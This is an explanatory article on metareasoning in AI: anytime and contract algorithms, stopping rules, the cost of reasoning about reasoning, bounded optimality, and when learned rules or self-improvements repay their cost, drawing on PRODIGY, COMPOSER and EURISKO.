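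Doubling the contract length each time gives the best ratio. If each contract is $b$ times as long as the last, the ratio approaches $b^2/(b-1)$, which is 4 when $b = 2$ and 4.5 when $b$ is either 1.5 or 3. Zilberstein, François Charpillet and Philippe Chassaing proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that irregular schedules can't beat 4 either. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) reports that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve a ratio of 4.

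More processors reduce the penalty. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, assign contracts to $m$ processors in turn, each contract $(m+1)^{1/m}$ times as long as the one before. They proved that the resulting ratio,

$$\frac{(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}}{m},$$

is the lowest possible. It comes to 2.6 for two processors, 1.9 for four and 1.06 for a hundred. López-Ortiz and colleagues proved the corresponding result for an agent that has $n$ problems to work on and doesn't know which answer it will need. The best ratio is then

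$$\frac{n}{m}\left(\frac{m+n}{n}\right)^{(m+n)/m},$$

or 6.75 for two problems on one processor. With as many processors as problems it is 4 again.

These are worst cases, measured in time rather than quality. With the profile $1 - e^{-t}$, a twelve-second contract achieves a quality of almost 1 and a three-second contract 0.95, so losing three-quarters of the time lowers the quality by only a twentieth. Zilberstein also reports on a student's system for diagnosing faulty components, whose interruptible version was about two times slower than its contract version, rather than the worst-case four.

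An agent can do better if it has some idea of when the interruption will come, a case studied in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020). One simple approach is to stretch or shrink the whole doubling schedule so that a contract ends at the predicted moment. That contract will have run for at least half the elapsed time, so the ratio is at most 2. If the prediction is wrong, the ratio is still guaranteed to be at most 4, but an interruption only slightly earlier than predicted can bring it back to nearly 4.

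### When one algorithm feeds another

A robot usually runs several algorithms in sequence. For instance, its vision program might build a map from camera images, and its planner might then find a route on that map. If the robot has only three seconds for both, it has to decide how much time to give each.

Zilberstein works out a simple case, in which the two profiles are $1 - e^{-\lambda_1 t}$ and $1 - e^{-\lambda_2 t}$ and the quality of the final result is their sum. If the first algorithm gets $x$ seconds out of $t$, the total quality is highest when another instant would be worth the same to either algorithm:

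$$\lambda_1 e^{-\lambda_1 x} = \lambda_2 e^{-\lambda_2 (t-x)}, \qquad x = \frac{\ln\lambda_1 - \ln\lambda_2 + \lambda_2 t}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}.$$

Suppose vision improves twice as fast as planning, with $\lambda_1 = 2$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$. If the robot has three seconds, vision should get 1.23 and planning 1.77, because vision soon reaches the flat part of its profile. But if the robot has only half a second, vision should get 0.4 seconds.

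Adding map quality and plan quality together is unrealistic for a robot, since even a perfect planner can't make up for a map with a missing wall. Conditional profiles handle this by giving the planner a separate curve for each level of map quality. A program that Zilberstein calls a compiler combines the profiles into one for the whole system and records the best way to divide each total time among the components. Finding the best division is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. It becomes easy if no result feeds into more than one later step, better inputs always produce better outputs, and each component has a limited number of inputs. The compiler can then work on one component at a time, and its work grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

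In a simulation of robot navigation, Zilberstein's anytime planner found paths about 10% longer than the shortest in roughly 30% of the time that a standard search needed. The robot can also revise how it divides time between vision and planning as it goes. If the vision program produces an unusually good map, the robot can recalculate how much of the remaining time to give its planner, or move the deadline.

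### Checking progress at a price

A probabilistic profile describes an algorithm's typical behaviour, but a particular run may go faster or slower, so an agent can watch the run and adjust. For this purpose, Hansen and Zilberstein use a dynamic performance profile, $\Pr(q_j \mid q_i, \Delta t)$, the probability that an answer of quality $q_i$ will reach quality $q_j$ after running for another $\Delta t$.

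Monitoring an algorithm as it runs also takes time, because the quality of an unfinished answer may be hard to determine. A route planner can measure the length of its current route, but a length of 260 is nearly perfect if the shortest possible route is 250, and very poor if the shortest is 100. The planner can't determine which is true until it has solved the problem. It can estimate the route's quality by calculating a lower bound on the shortest length and comparing the route with that, but the calculation takes time.

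Hansen and Zilberstein therefore let the agent decide both how long to run the algorithm and whether to check it afterwards. If $U(q,t)$ is the utility of an answer of quality $q$ at time $t$, and each check costs $C$, the best achievable value is

$$V(q_i,t) = \max_{\Delta t}\ \max\Big\{\sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i,\Delta t)\,U(q_j,t+\Delta t),\ \ \sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i,\Delta t)\,V(q_j,t+\Delta t) - C\Big\}.$$

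The first sum is the value of running for $\Delta t$ and then acting without a check. The second is the value of checking and then deciding again. Dynamic programming can solve the equation in advance by working backwards from the latest possible stopping time, so the agent only has to look up its next step in a table.

Suppose that after one second a planner has a route of quality 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability. Another second would raise the 0.5 to 0.8 and leave the 0.9 unchanged, and each second of planning reduces the value of the result by 0.1. Always stopping after one second gives an average value of 0.6, and always running for two gives 0.65. If the planner checks the route after one second and continues only with the poor one, the average is 0.7, minus any value lost to the check. Checking is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the value by less than 0.05.

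This policy is optimal if future improvement depends only on current quality and the profile is correct, but neither is guaranteed. Two routes of equal length may have very different prospects for improvement, and the problems used to build the profile may differ from those the agent meets later. In *Best-first Utility-guided Search*, Ruml and Do object to the extensive training data that such stopping policies need. They propose a search algorithm that uses the trade-off between time and quality to guide the search itself.

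### Predicting the profile during the run

Another way to avoid the training data is to use the beginning of each run to predict the rest. In *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (2018), Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein pointed out that building a profile often means solving more than a thousand problems to completion, and doing so again whenever the algorithm changes. Their method records the quality of the answer about every tenth of a second, fits a curve with diminishing returns to these measurements, and uses the curve to project the rest of the run. One version stops when the next step no longer seems worthwhile, and the other when stopping at any later point on the projected curve looks no better than stopping now.

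They compared each version with Hansen and Zilberstein's corresponding method, which used a profile built in advance. The route-planning problems had 50 to 90 cities. The robot had to find a path with a low risk of hitting obstacles on simulated maps of an office and two mines.

| Task and measure | Looking ahead, online prediction | Looking ahead, stored profile | One step, online prediction | One step, stored profile |
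|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cities, utility lost | 1.1% | 1.8% | 14.3% | 33.8% |
| 90 cities, utility lost | 1.4% | 3.7% | 37.4% | 55.6% |
| Robot in office, utility | 88.4 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 44.1 |
| Robot in small mine, utility | 87.9 | 56.0 | 86.7 | 52.9 |
| Robot in large mine, utility | 86.7 | 70.8 | 84.6 | 65.8 |

Online prediction did better than a stored profile in every comparison. On two other kinds of problem, job scheduling and assigning facilities to locations, the versions that looked ahead differed by only 1% to 7%. Looking one step ahead worked badly for route planning with either kind of prediction. For the robot, whose planner improves smoothly, looking one step ahead with online prediction worked nearly as well as looking further. With a stored profile, it did far worse in the office.

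A simple curve fitted online can beat Hansen and Zilberstein's provably optimal policy because their proof assumes that the profile describes the algorithm exactly. A profile averaged over many problems may fit the current one poorly, and it goes out of date if the computer has less memory or processing power available than when researchers built it. The online method still depends on choosing a suitable type of curve, and would have trouble with a planner that makes no progress for two seconds and then improves suddenly.

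### Changing the algorithm's settings while it runs

Many anytime algorithms have settings that affect how quickly their solutions improve. Anytime weighted A*, a method for finding paths, ranks each partial path by its cost so far plus $w$ times an estimate of the cost remaining. A large $w$ favors partial paths that seem close to the goal, so the algorithm finds some path quickly, while a small $w$ makes it search more widely, which takes longer but may lead to a better path.

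*Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning* (Bhatia, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) trained a neural network to adjust the weight during the search and decide when to stop. The network observed the quality of the current path, the time used and statistics about the partial paths still under consideration. It learned by trial and error on 15,000 practice problems, and the researchers then tested it on 1,000 new problems of each of four kinds, including sliding-tile puzzles and navigation on a grid. The network did at least as well as the best standard way of setting the weight when it could only adjust the weight, and it achieved the highest average utility on all four kinds when it could also stop early.

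They also tried the approach on RRT*, which plans a robot's movements by growing a tree of randomly sampled paths. The network chose how far the tree could grow at each step and which part of the map to sample. After 1,000 samples, its plans had an average quality of 0.73, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 for two fixed settings that sampled the whole map. These experiments used new problems of the same kinds as in training, so they don't show how well the network would do on other kinds. The network selects only from settings its designers provided and does not rewrite the search algorithm.

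### Planning while the world moves on

In most of these experiments, the designers set the cost of time. Magnino, Marino and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Metareasoning*, argue that a moving robot doesn't need such a penalty, because the world changes while it plans and late decisions already lead to worse results. Zilberstein's theory allowed for a changing environment, but the agent needed a model of the probability of each future state. Recent systems instead learn from results how long to plan.

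Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained a small network to choose the planning time in five games. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, it could choose one to four frames. During a longer search, a fast policy supplied the moves until the planned one was ready. The planner ran 32 simulations per frame whatever the network chose, so the total computation stayed the same and only its timing changed. In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board didn't change during planning, but planning used up the player's clock. The network outperformed every fixed planning time in all five games, and choosing a planning time took far less computation than the planning itself.

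Magnino and colleagues studied robots that carry out a fixed sequence of movements while computing the next sequence. A longer sequence gives the planner more time, but the robot can't react to anything unexpected until the sequence ends. In 300 simulated navigation trials, robots using a fixed length reached the goal most often with five-step sequences and earned the highest total reward with one-step sequences. A learned policy that varied the length did better on both measures.

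### When measured quality misleads

All the stopping rules above that monitor a run rely on a measure of progress that may not match the agent's goal. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) examines planners that use a learned model of the world to refine an action step by step. The planner can observe its plan's predicted cost, but not whether the plan will succeed. More refinement may keep lowering the predicted cost after the chance of success has begun to fall.

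The paper proves that two problems can have identical records of predicted cost but different best stopping points. A rule that uses only this record stops at the same point in both, so it loses some chance of success in at least one. The proof applies to an idealised planner that uses the same number of refinement steps throughout a task. For a planner that chooses the number again at each step of the task, the paper suggests that the stopping rule may also need to compare the model's predictions with what happens. The delivery robot could do this by timing its drive along the first few streets. If they take much longer than predicted, further search with the same driving-time estimates may produce a route that only looks faster.

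## The cost of reasoning about reasoning, and ways to end the regress

At the swing bridge, a one-minute calculation saved the delivery robot 3.2 minutes on average. But the robot could only know this by first working out what the calculation was worth, which also takes time. If that took four minutes, the robot would do worse than if it had set off along the main road. It could first ask whether to work out the value at all, but answering that takes time too, and so on without end.

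The statistician Leonard Savage, who formulated the modern theory of subjective expected utility, raised this problem in 1967. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, begins with Savage's example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires the person to compute the digit, even if doing so costs more than they could win. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox.

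In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) describe a metareasoning agent as one that picks the policy $\pi$ that maximises $U(\pi) - C(\pi)$, the policy's utility minus the cost of evaluating it. But $U' = U - C$ is also a function to maximise, and maximising it has its own cost $C'$. Each new problem is typically harder than the last. They conclude that metareasoning can be a useful technique but can't define what rationality means for a limited agent. In their own model, the agent keeps improving its policy until it runs out of resources, at a moment it can't foresee. The agent never weighs utility against cost, although to an observer it seems to have done so.

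### Is the regress a paradox?

Lipman's answer to Savage is that the regress need not be a paradox. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent has all the information it needs but doesn't know what that information implies. An economist modelling this agent would start with the two options and add ways of finding out more, such as testing the number on a computer. The agent may not know how long the test would take, so the economist would then add ways of finding that out, such as consulting a book of algorithms. These bring further uncertainties, which call for further options.

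Lipman proved that the list of options eventually stops growing. An ordinary infinite sequence of additions may not complete the list, because some procedures draw on every level of the sequence and so belong to no single level. Lipman therefore extended the sequence with the transfinite numbers of set theory, and showed that the list eventually includes every available way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options on it. The proof assumes a very high limit on how much a single computation can reveal.

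The agent doesn't have to go through this sequence. The economist goes through it to build the model, and can then assume that the agent picks whichever option looks best to it. The idea of a limited agent that chooses its own way of thinking is therefore consistent, but the proof doesn't help anyone build such an agent. It shows that a complete list of options exists but not how to write it down, and the option that looks best to the agent may be a bad one. Lipman also points out that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure.

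### What optimal metareasoning would take

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that plan while acting, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. The rover's object-level problem is a Markov decision process in which it tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. At each step it can take the action its planner currently recommends, or choose an action called NOP ("no operation") and think. Thinking has a cost, and the world may change while the rover thinks.

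They treat the planner as a computer program $B$ and write $\chi$ for its complete internal state after a given number of instructions. A state of the metalevel problem is a pair $(s,\chi)$, which combines the state of the world with the state of the planner. If the agent thinks, the planner executes one more instruction while the world moves on, and the probability of reaching $(s',\chi')$ is

$$T(s,\text{NOP},s')\cdot T^{B}(\chi,\chi').$$

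If the agent acts, only the world changes. The solution to this metalevel problem is the best rule for switching between thinking and acting with that planner.

Lin and colleagues proved that finding this rule is at most polynomially harder than running the planner until it finishes. Their method runs the planner to completion, records each of its internal states, pairs each one with every state of the world, and solves the resulting decision process. This can still be a lot of work, since a planner that runs for a million instructions on a map with 400 positions gives 400 million metalevel states. Building the metalevel problem this way also solves the original one, so the agent no longer needs to decide how long to plan. Lin and colleagues could not rule this out without further assumptions about the planner. Because metareasoning takes so much longer than planning, the agent would also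 have to decide how much time to give it, which starts the regress again.

The agent in this model has only one planner and decides only whether to keep running it. Choosing among several computations can be much harder, as Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) showed in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*. In their example, a newspaper company has five hours of computing time to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and knows how much it would save by spending any given amount of that time on each city. It can save 2.5 units by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city and save 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't find the best division of time by adding one hour at a time.

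Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete in general, even with perfect predictions. It becomes easy if returns diminish from the start in every city, but many algorithms don't meet this condition because they have a setup phase that produces nothing. When the results of thinking are uncertain, just choosing which option to evaluate first is NP-hard, even if the agent can evaluate each option only once.

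### A cheap rule at one level

An agent can avoid the regress by using a metalevel rule whose own computation is small enough to ignore. Lin and colleagues did this with the myopic rule, counting each round of planning as one computation. Their planner keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each action, lowers these bounds as it runs, and recommends the action with the lowest bound. To estimate the value of another round, the agent assumes that each bound will fall by some fraction of its most recent drop.

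Suppose the robot's upper bound for the northern route is 50 minutes, after a drop of 4 in the last round, and its bound for the southern route is 52 minutes, after a drop of 10. If both fall by the same fraction $\rho$ of their last drop, the southern route looks better once $\rho$ exceeds 1/3. With every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely, the expected gain from another round is

$$\int_{1/3}^{1} \big[(50-4\rho)-(52-10\rho)\big]\,d\rho = \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

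The robot should therefore think again if another round takes less than 1⅓ minutes. The rule can still make the robot stop too early, but it applies the rule again at every step, so it can go on thinking.

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated 100-by-100 grid where winds push the agent. To measure how much metareasoning could help, they defined the metareasoning gap as the expected cost of the agent's starting policy divided by the expected cost under optimal metareasoning. Nobody could compute the optimal cost, so they used the cost of the best policy when planning adds no cost, which gives an upper limit on the gap.

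| Simulated world | Effect of thinking | Cost of starting policy | Cost of best policy | Upper limit on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random winds, varying cost of thinking | Agent stays in place | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Random winds, varying cost of acting | Agent stays in place | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Expensive start | Agent stays in place, at about ten times the usual cost in the first cell | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
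| Headwinds | Wind moves the agent, mostly away from the goal | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| Headwinds with an extra tailwind | Wind moves the agent, but it can recover more easily | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

With random winds, the rule beat every simpler strategy at every cost setting, including strategies whose amount of thinking was tuned to that setting. In the world where thinking had a higher cost in the first cell, the agent thought once there, then moved on and did the rest of its thinking where the cost was lower.

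The rule gained little in the headwinds, where thinking one to three times at the start and never again was nearly optimal. The agent often did well, but the wind sometimes carried it to a cell it had never considered. It had no record of how the bounds had fallen there, so it had to think again, and the wind carried it further off. With the extra tailwind, recovery was easier and the rule did much better, even though the gap was smaller. The gap at the starting point can therefore be a poor predictor of how much metareasoning will help later.

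Lin and colleagues also tried looking several rounds ahead, which should have corrected the rule's main weakness, but this performed poorly because the errors in each prediction accumulated.

### Dividing the budget

Sometimes it is worth spending more on metareasoning, because it can make the later work faster. The robot might first group its parcels by district, for example, so that its planner finds a good route sooner. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, asked how to divide time between such preparation and the work itself. They wrote the total time as

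$$t = t_e + t_m + t_{mm},$$

where $t_e$ is the time spent executing the solution, $t_m$ the time spent on metareasoning, and $t_{mm}$ the time it takes to choose the division.

Suppose a planner reaches quality $1 - e^{-kt_e}$ and the robot needs quality $f$. Preparation raises the planner's rate of improvement from $k_0$ to $k_0 + l\,t_m$. The robot then wants to minimise

$$t_m + \frac{-\ln(1-f)}{k_0 + l\,t_m} + t_{mm},$$

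and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$t_m = \frac{\sqrt{-l\ln(1-f)} - k_0}{l}.$$

The formula Horvitz and Breese print for this case differs, apparently by mistake, but this one follows from their condition for the minimum. With $k_0 = 0.1$ and $f = 0.9$, the planner needs 23.0 seconds without preparation. If each second of preparation adds 0.04 to the rate, the robot should prepare for 5.1 seconds and plan for 7.6, a total of 12.7 seconds. If each second adds less than about 0.004, the robot shouldn't prepare at all.

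The regress stops at $t_{mm}$, which is small and constant because people did the algebra beforehand and the robot only has to insert the numbers. Horvitz and Breese set it at a hundredth of a second in one example. But how well the formula works depends on how accurately the robot knows how much preparation helps, which someone has to measure. Breese and Horvitz (1990), in *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, applied the approach to a program that could look for a better way to set up a probability calculation before running it. They found that the benefit of optimising the division of time between the search and the calculation depended heavily on how quickly the answer lost value with delay.

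### Learning the rule in advance

A designer who can't derive a good metalevel rule may be able to train one. Callaway, Gul and colleagues, in *Learning to select computations*, started from the observation that a computation's benefit usually lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The lower one is the benefit that the myopic rule would count, $VOI_1$, and the upper one is the value of perfect information, $VPI$. Their method estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mixture,

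$$\widehat{VOC} = w_1\,VOI_1 + w_2\,VPI + w_3\,VPI_{sub} - w_4\,\text{cost},$$

where $VPI_{sub}$ is the value of perfect information about only those unknowns that the computation concerns. The first three weights add up to 1. An optimisation program tries different weights on thousands of practice problems and keeps those that earn the most after costs. The agent then uses these estimates in place of the true values.

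One of their examples shows why the mixture helps. A tornado is approaching, and an emergency manager can run simulations of its effect on each city. Evacuating a city costs 1, failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits costs 20, and each city starts with a 10% chance of serious damage. The manager evacuates by default, since staying has an expected cost of 2. In their model, one reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 5%, which makes the expected costs of staying and evacuating equal. The myopic rule therefore gives the first simulation no value. A second reassuring result would lower the chance to 3.3%, and staying would then save, on average, a third of the cost of an evacuation. Both simulations are reassuring 85.5% of the time, so together they are worth 0.285.

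When the agent had to choose among two to five options, the learned rule earned 99.1% as much as the optimal policy. The myopic rule earned about 91%, and a standard deep reinforcement learning system did worse still, despite training on more than five times as many problems. On planning problems small enough to compute the optimum, the learned rule earned 98.4% as much as the optimal policy. The researchers could not compute the optimum for larger problems, but the learned rule still did better than the myopic one there.

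Callaway and colleagues also counted the time the agent spent on metareasoning. In the tornado scenario, the manager had 24 hours, and each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation took a few milliseconds. Even when they counted each choice as 3.6 seconds, metareasoning took the time of at most one simulation, and the learned rule made better evacuation decisions than spreading simulations evenly across the cities. But an even spread is easy to beat, and they didn't count the time spent on training, which took place before the emergency. Training time matters less if the agent uses the rule many times. The method also requires an exact model of how each computation will change the agent's beliefs.

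More recent systems use language models for metareasoning. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports that an explicit metareasoning component improved three frontier models on all four benchmarks tested.

### The best program for the machine

Each of these methods leaves some computation out of the agent's optimisation. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue that the agent shouldn't have to optimise its own thinking. They ask instead which program would produce the best results on a given machine.

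Let $M$ be the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ a set of environments with known probabilities. $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of everything that happens when program $l$ runs on $M$ in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l_{opt} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

The value $V$ already accounts for the time spent thinking at every level, because the world keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that loses on time gets the score for a loss, whether it spent the time considering moves or deciding which moves to consider. The best program may do metareasoning if that improves its results, but it doesn't have to prove or even represent that it is the best.

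Some program always meets this standard. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs, so at least one of them has the highest expected score at tournament chess. Perfect rationality, by contrast, may require moves that no program could find in time.

Russell and Subramanian used a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters to show that people can find such a program in a simple case. The machine has a set of neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, it has to act on the answer from the best network that has finished. If it knows the arrival time, it should run the most accurate network that will finish by then. When arrivals are unpredictable, it may do better to run several networks in turn.

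Suppose one network is right 60% of the time and takes one second, another is right 90% of the time and takes four seconds, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. Either network alone gives a correct answer in time with probability 0.54. Running the fast one and then the slow one raises the probability to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.69.

Russell and Subramanian gave an algorithm that finds the best sequence of networks for any distribution of arrival times. In simulations with 40 networks and six letters arriving a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrival times became less regular. The proof of optimality covers only programs that run a sequence of the given networks, so another kind of program might do better.

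Exact bounded optimality is hard to prove for more complicated programs, and a small change to the machine can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, modelled on the way computer scientists ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms. Let $V^*(l,M,n,\mathbf{E})$ be the program's value in the worst environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be a machine $k$ times as fast as $M$. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every other program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

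$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}).$$

In other words, on hard enough problems, a machine $k$ times as fast would make up for any weakness in the program. This means little if $k$ is enormous, but for the mail sorter, a program built on the doubling schedule for contract algorithms met this standard with $k = 4$, regardless of how the mail arrived.

Under either standard, someone or something still has to find a good program. In the mail-sorting example, the designers' algorithm does this before the first letter arrives, so the search takes none of the machine's sorting time. A learning algorithm can do part of this work. Russell and Subramanian proved that if each learned network is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with the same running time, and the estimate of its accuracy is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the resulting program is within $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$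 of the optimum. With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, the program falls short of the optimum by at most 0.04.

That learning also happens outside the agent, and the result assumes that future letters resemble the training letters. Russell and Subramanian left open what happens when the agent does its own learning. They expected that if its memory were too small for a program that works well throughout its life, the agent would have to rewrite itself as its current program became obsolete. Searching for a better program would then take up the agent's own time.

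## When improving a procedure repays its cost

Before the delivery robot spends time building a faster planner, it has to estimate how often it will use the planner again and how likely the improvement is to work.

### The investment comparison

Suppose a change to a procedure works with probability $p$ and saves $s$ seconds per use, and the agent expects to use the procedure $n$ more times. If finding, testing and maintaining the change takes $C$ seconds in total, the change is worth attempting when

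$$p\,s\,n > C.$$

Suppose the robot has an idea that would save 2 seconds each time it plans a route, it expects to plan 1,000 more routes, and the work would take 1,800 seconds. If the idea is certain to succeed, the robot saves 2,000 seconds, for a net gain of 200. If the idea has a 50% chance of success, the expected saving is only 1,000 seconds, so the robot loses 800 seconds on average. The work saves time on average only if the probability of success is above 0.9.

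This treats the thousandth saving as equal to the first, but the new code may not last that long. Suppose that after each use there is a 0.1% chance that something makes it useless, such as a new map format. The expected saving is then

$$2\,(1 + 0.999 + 0.999^2 + \dots + 0.999^{999}) \approx 1{,}265 \text{ seconds},$$

which is too little even if the idea is certain to work. Discounting future savings by 0.1% per use, because the robot's owner prefers to have them sooner, gives the same figure.

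The option to stop searching, by contrast, raises the expected gain. Suppose the odds are even, but the first 100 seconds of work will show whether the idea is sound. The robot always spends those 100 seconds, and in half of cases it spends another 1,700 to save 2,000. The average result is 0.5 × 300 − 100, a gain of 50 seconds, compared with a loss of 800 if it always did all 1,800 seconds of work. When 800 seconds of work remain, the robot should continue if it thinks the chance of success is above 0.4, however much time it has already spent.

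Some changes also make later changes cheaper. If the robot plans ten more improvements at 1,800 seconds each, and this one would cut the cost of each by 10%, success brings a further benefit $B$ of 1,800 seconds. The condition becomes

$$p\,(s\,n + B) > C,$$

and at even odds the expected saving is 1,900 seconds, enough to justify the work. The robot should count $B$ only if it would really make the later improvements. This term is what makes self-improvement recursive. Researchers who build self-rewriting agents call the capacity to produce good successors metaproductivity, and growth models include a similar term for the economy as a whole.

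### Correct rules that slow a system down

The saving per use can also be negative, even when a change does exactly what it should. Suppose the robot learns never to consider routes through the market square on market days. The rule saves 5 seconds of planning in the 10% of cases where it applies, but the planner spends 0.6 seconds on every use checking whether it applies. The average saving is 0.5 seconds, so the rule loses 0.1 seconds per use. It would save time overall if it applied in more than 12% of cases, or if the check took less than 0.5 seconds.

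Researchers call this the utility problem, a term from Steven Minton's work in the 1980s on a planning program called PRODIGY. At each step of its search, PRODIGY chose which line of search to continue, which goal to pursue, which action to use and which objects to use it on. Its learning component, PRODIGY/EBL, used explanation-based learning (EBL). It analyzed choices that had turned out well or badly, used its model of the task to prove why, and turned each proof into a general rule for later searches.

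A proof that a search control rule is correct does not show that the rule is worth checking. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, required that a rule's total benefits outweigh the total cost of testing whether it applies. Minton (1988) pointed out in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* that most earlier explanation-based learning systems measured neither quantity.

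*Learning Search Control Knowledge*, Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book of the same name, describes Minton's remedy. PRODIGY/EBL first simplified each new rule so that it took less time to check. It then monitored the rule on real problems and discarded it if checking took more time than the rule was estimated to save. The program kept only about a fifth of the rules.

Minton tested the system on several hundred randomly generated problems in stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY solved problems two to three times as fast with the surviving rules as without them, which was close to its speed with rules written by people. Both the simplification and the accounting were critical to this result. But a rule that removes options at every step of a search should help far more on large problems than on small ones, and Zito-Wolf found no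 clear sign of this in the data. Minton had also arranged the training problems from easy to hard, because easy problems produced the best rules, but an agent learning on the job can't choose the order of its problems.

In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990), Etzioni argued that PRODIGY/EBL's success depended on the structure of the tasks. It did well where it could find nonrecursive explanations, which don't explain a fact by another fact of the same kind. An explanation of how to clear a block by first clearing the block on top of it, for example, is recursive. STATIC, a program that looked for nonrecursive explanations in the task description instead of learning from examples, matched PRODIGY/EBL on all of Minton's tasks.

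Rules that each take little time to check can still slow an agent down if it learns many of them. A thousand rules that each take a hundredth of a second to check add ten seconds to every decision. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* calls this cumulative slowdown the "average growth effect" and distinguishes it from the problem of single rules that take a long time to check.

### The value of a change depends on the other changes

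PRODIGY/EBL evaluated each rule as if the others did not affect it. Suppose two rules each stop the robot's planner from exploring the same dead end. Either one alone saves 5 seconds in 20% of cases and takes 0.6 seconds to check, for an average gain of 0.4 seconds. With both, the planner still saves only 1 second on average but spends 1.2 seconds checking, so it is slower than with neither. A system that credits each rule with the full saving would keep both.

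Gratch and DeJong (1992) reported that PRODIGY/EBL could produce a planner up to ten times slower than the original. They attributed this to PRODIGY/EBL's ignoring interactions between rules and estimating each rule's savings from a single example. In their system, COMPOSER, a rule's value is the change in average planning time from adding it to the current planner, so that value can change whenever the planner does.

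COMPOSER estimates how much time each candidate rule would save the planner. It solves each problem once, noting where each candidate would have applied without acting on it, because solving every problem with and without each rule would take too long when there are many candidates. For each rule, COMPOSER adds up the time the planner spent on paths the rule would have ruled out, then subtracts the time spent checking the rule. When it is confident that some rules help, it adopts the best one and discards the statistics on all the others, because they were collected before the planner changed.

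How long this takes depends on how variable the savings are. If a rule saves $\bar X$ seconds on average over $n$ problems, with standard deviation $V$, COMPOSER waits until

$$n > a^2\,\frac{V^2}{\bar X^2},$$

where $a$ is about 1.64 for 90% confidence. With a standard deviation of 1 second, an average saving of half a second takes about a dozen problems to confirm, and a saving of a tenth of a second takes about 270. If the robot had to run those 270 problems specially, at 10 seconds each, it would spend 2,700 seconds confirming a rule that saves 100 seconds over 1,000 uses. Small improvements can therefore be real and still not worth testing.

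Gratch and DeJong compared COMPOSER with four other methods of accepting rules, including their own version of the method used in STATIC, on three kinds of task. Each system learned from 100 problems and then solved 100 new ones. COMPOSER's planners were the fastest on all three tasks. COMPOSER adopted no rules on one task, which was chosen because the criteria used by PRODIGY/EBL and STATIC had both done harm there. PALO, a more cautious method, guarantees that its error rate stays below a set limit. It accepted no rules within 100 problems, so Gratch and DeJong let it continue until it adopted one rule or reached 10,000 problems.

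### EURISKO's worth ratings

PRODIGY and COMPOSER could add and remove rules, but their methods for judging those rules were fixed. *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, described a program of the same name that could change much more of itself. The program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to invent and test new concepts. It stored the heuristics in the same form as the concepts, so one heuristic could examine, alter or create another.

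Each item in EURISKO had a "Worth" rating between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with experience. The program spent much of its time designing fleets for a science-fiction war game. It first rated a weapon called the energy gun at 500, then lowered the rating to 100 as ships armed with it kept losing simulated battles, because enough armour made a ship immune to the gun. A separate rating recorded how useful an item had been to the program's own work, including how little computing time it had wasted.

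EURISKO formed its own rule about when to invest in a better procedure. While exploring number theory, it found that multiplying numbers was quick, but finding every way to factor a number took longer than looking for a faster method. It generalised this into a heuristic that if it needs the inverse of a function even once, it should usually search for a fast way to compute it. The saving $s$ was large enough to justify the search even when $n = 1$.

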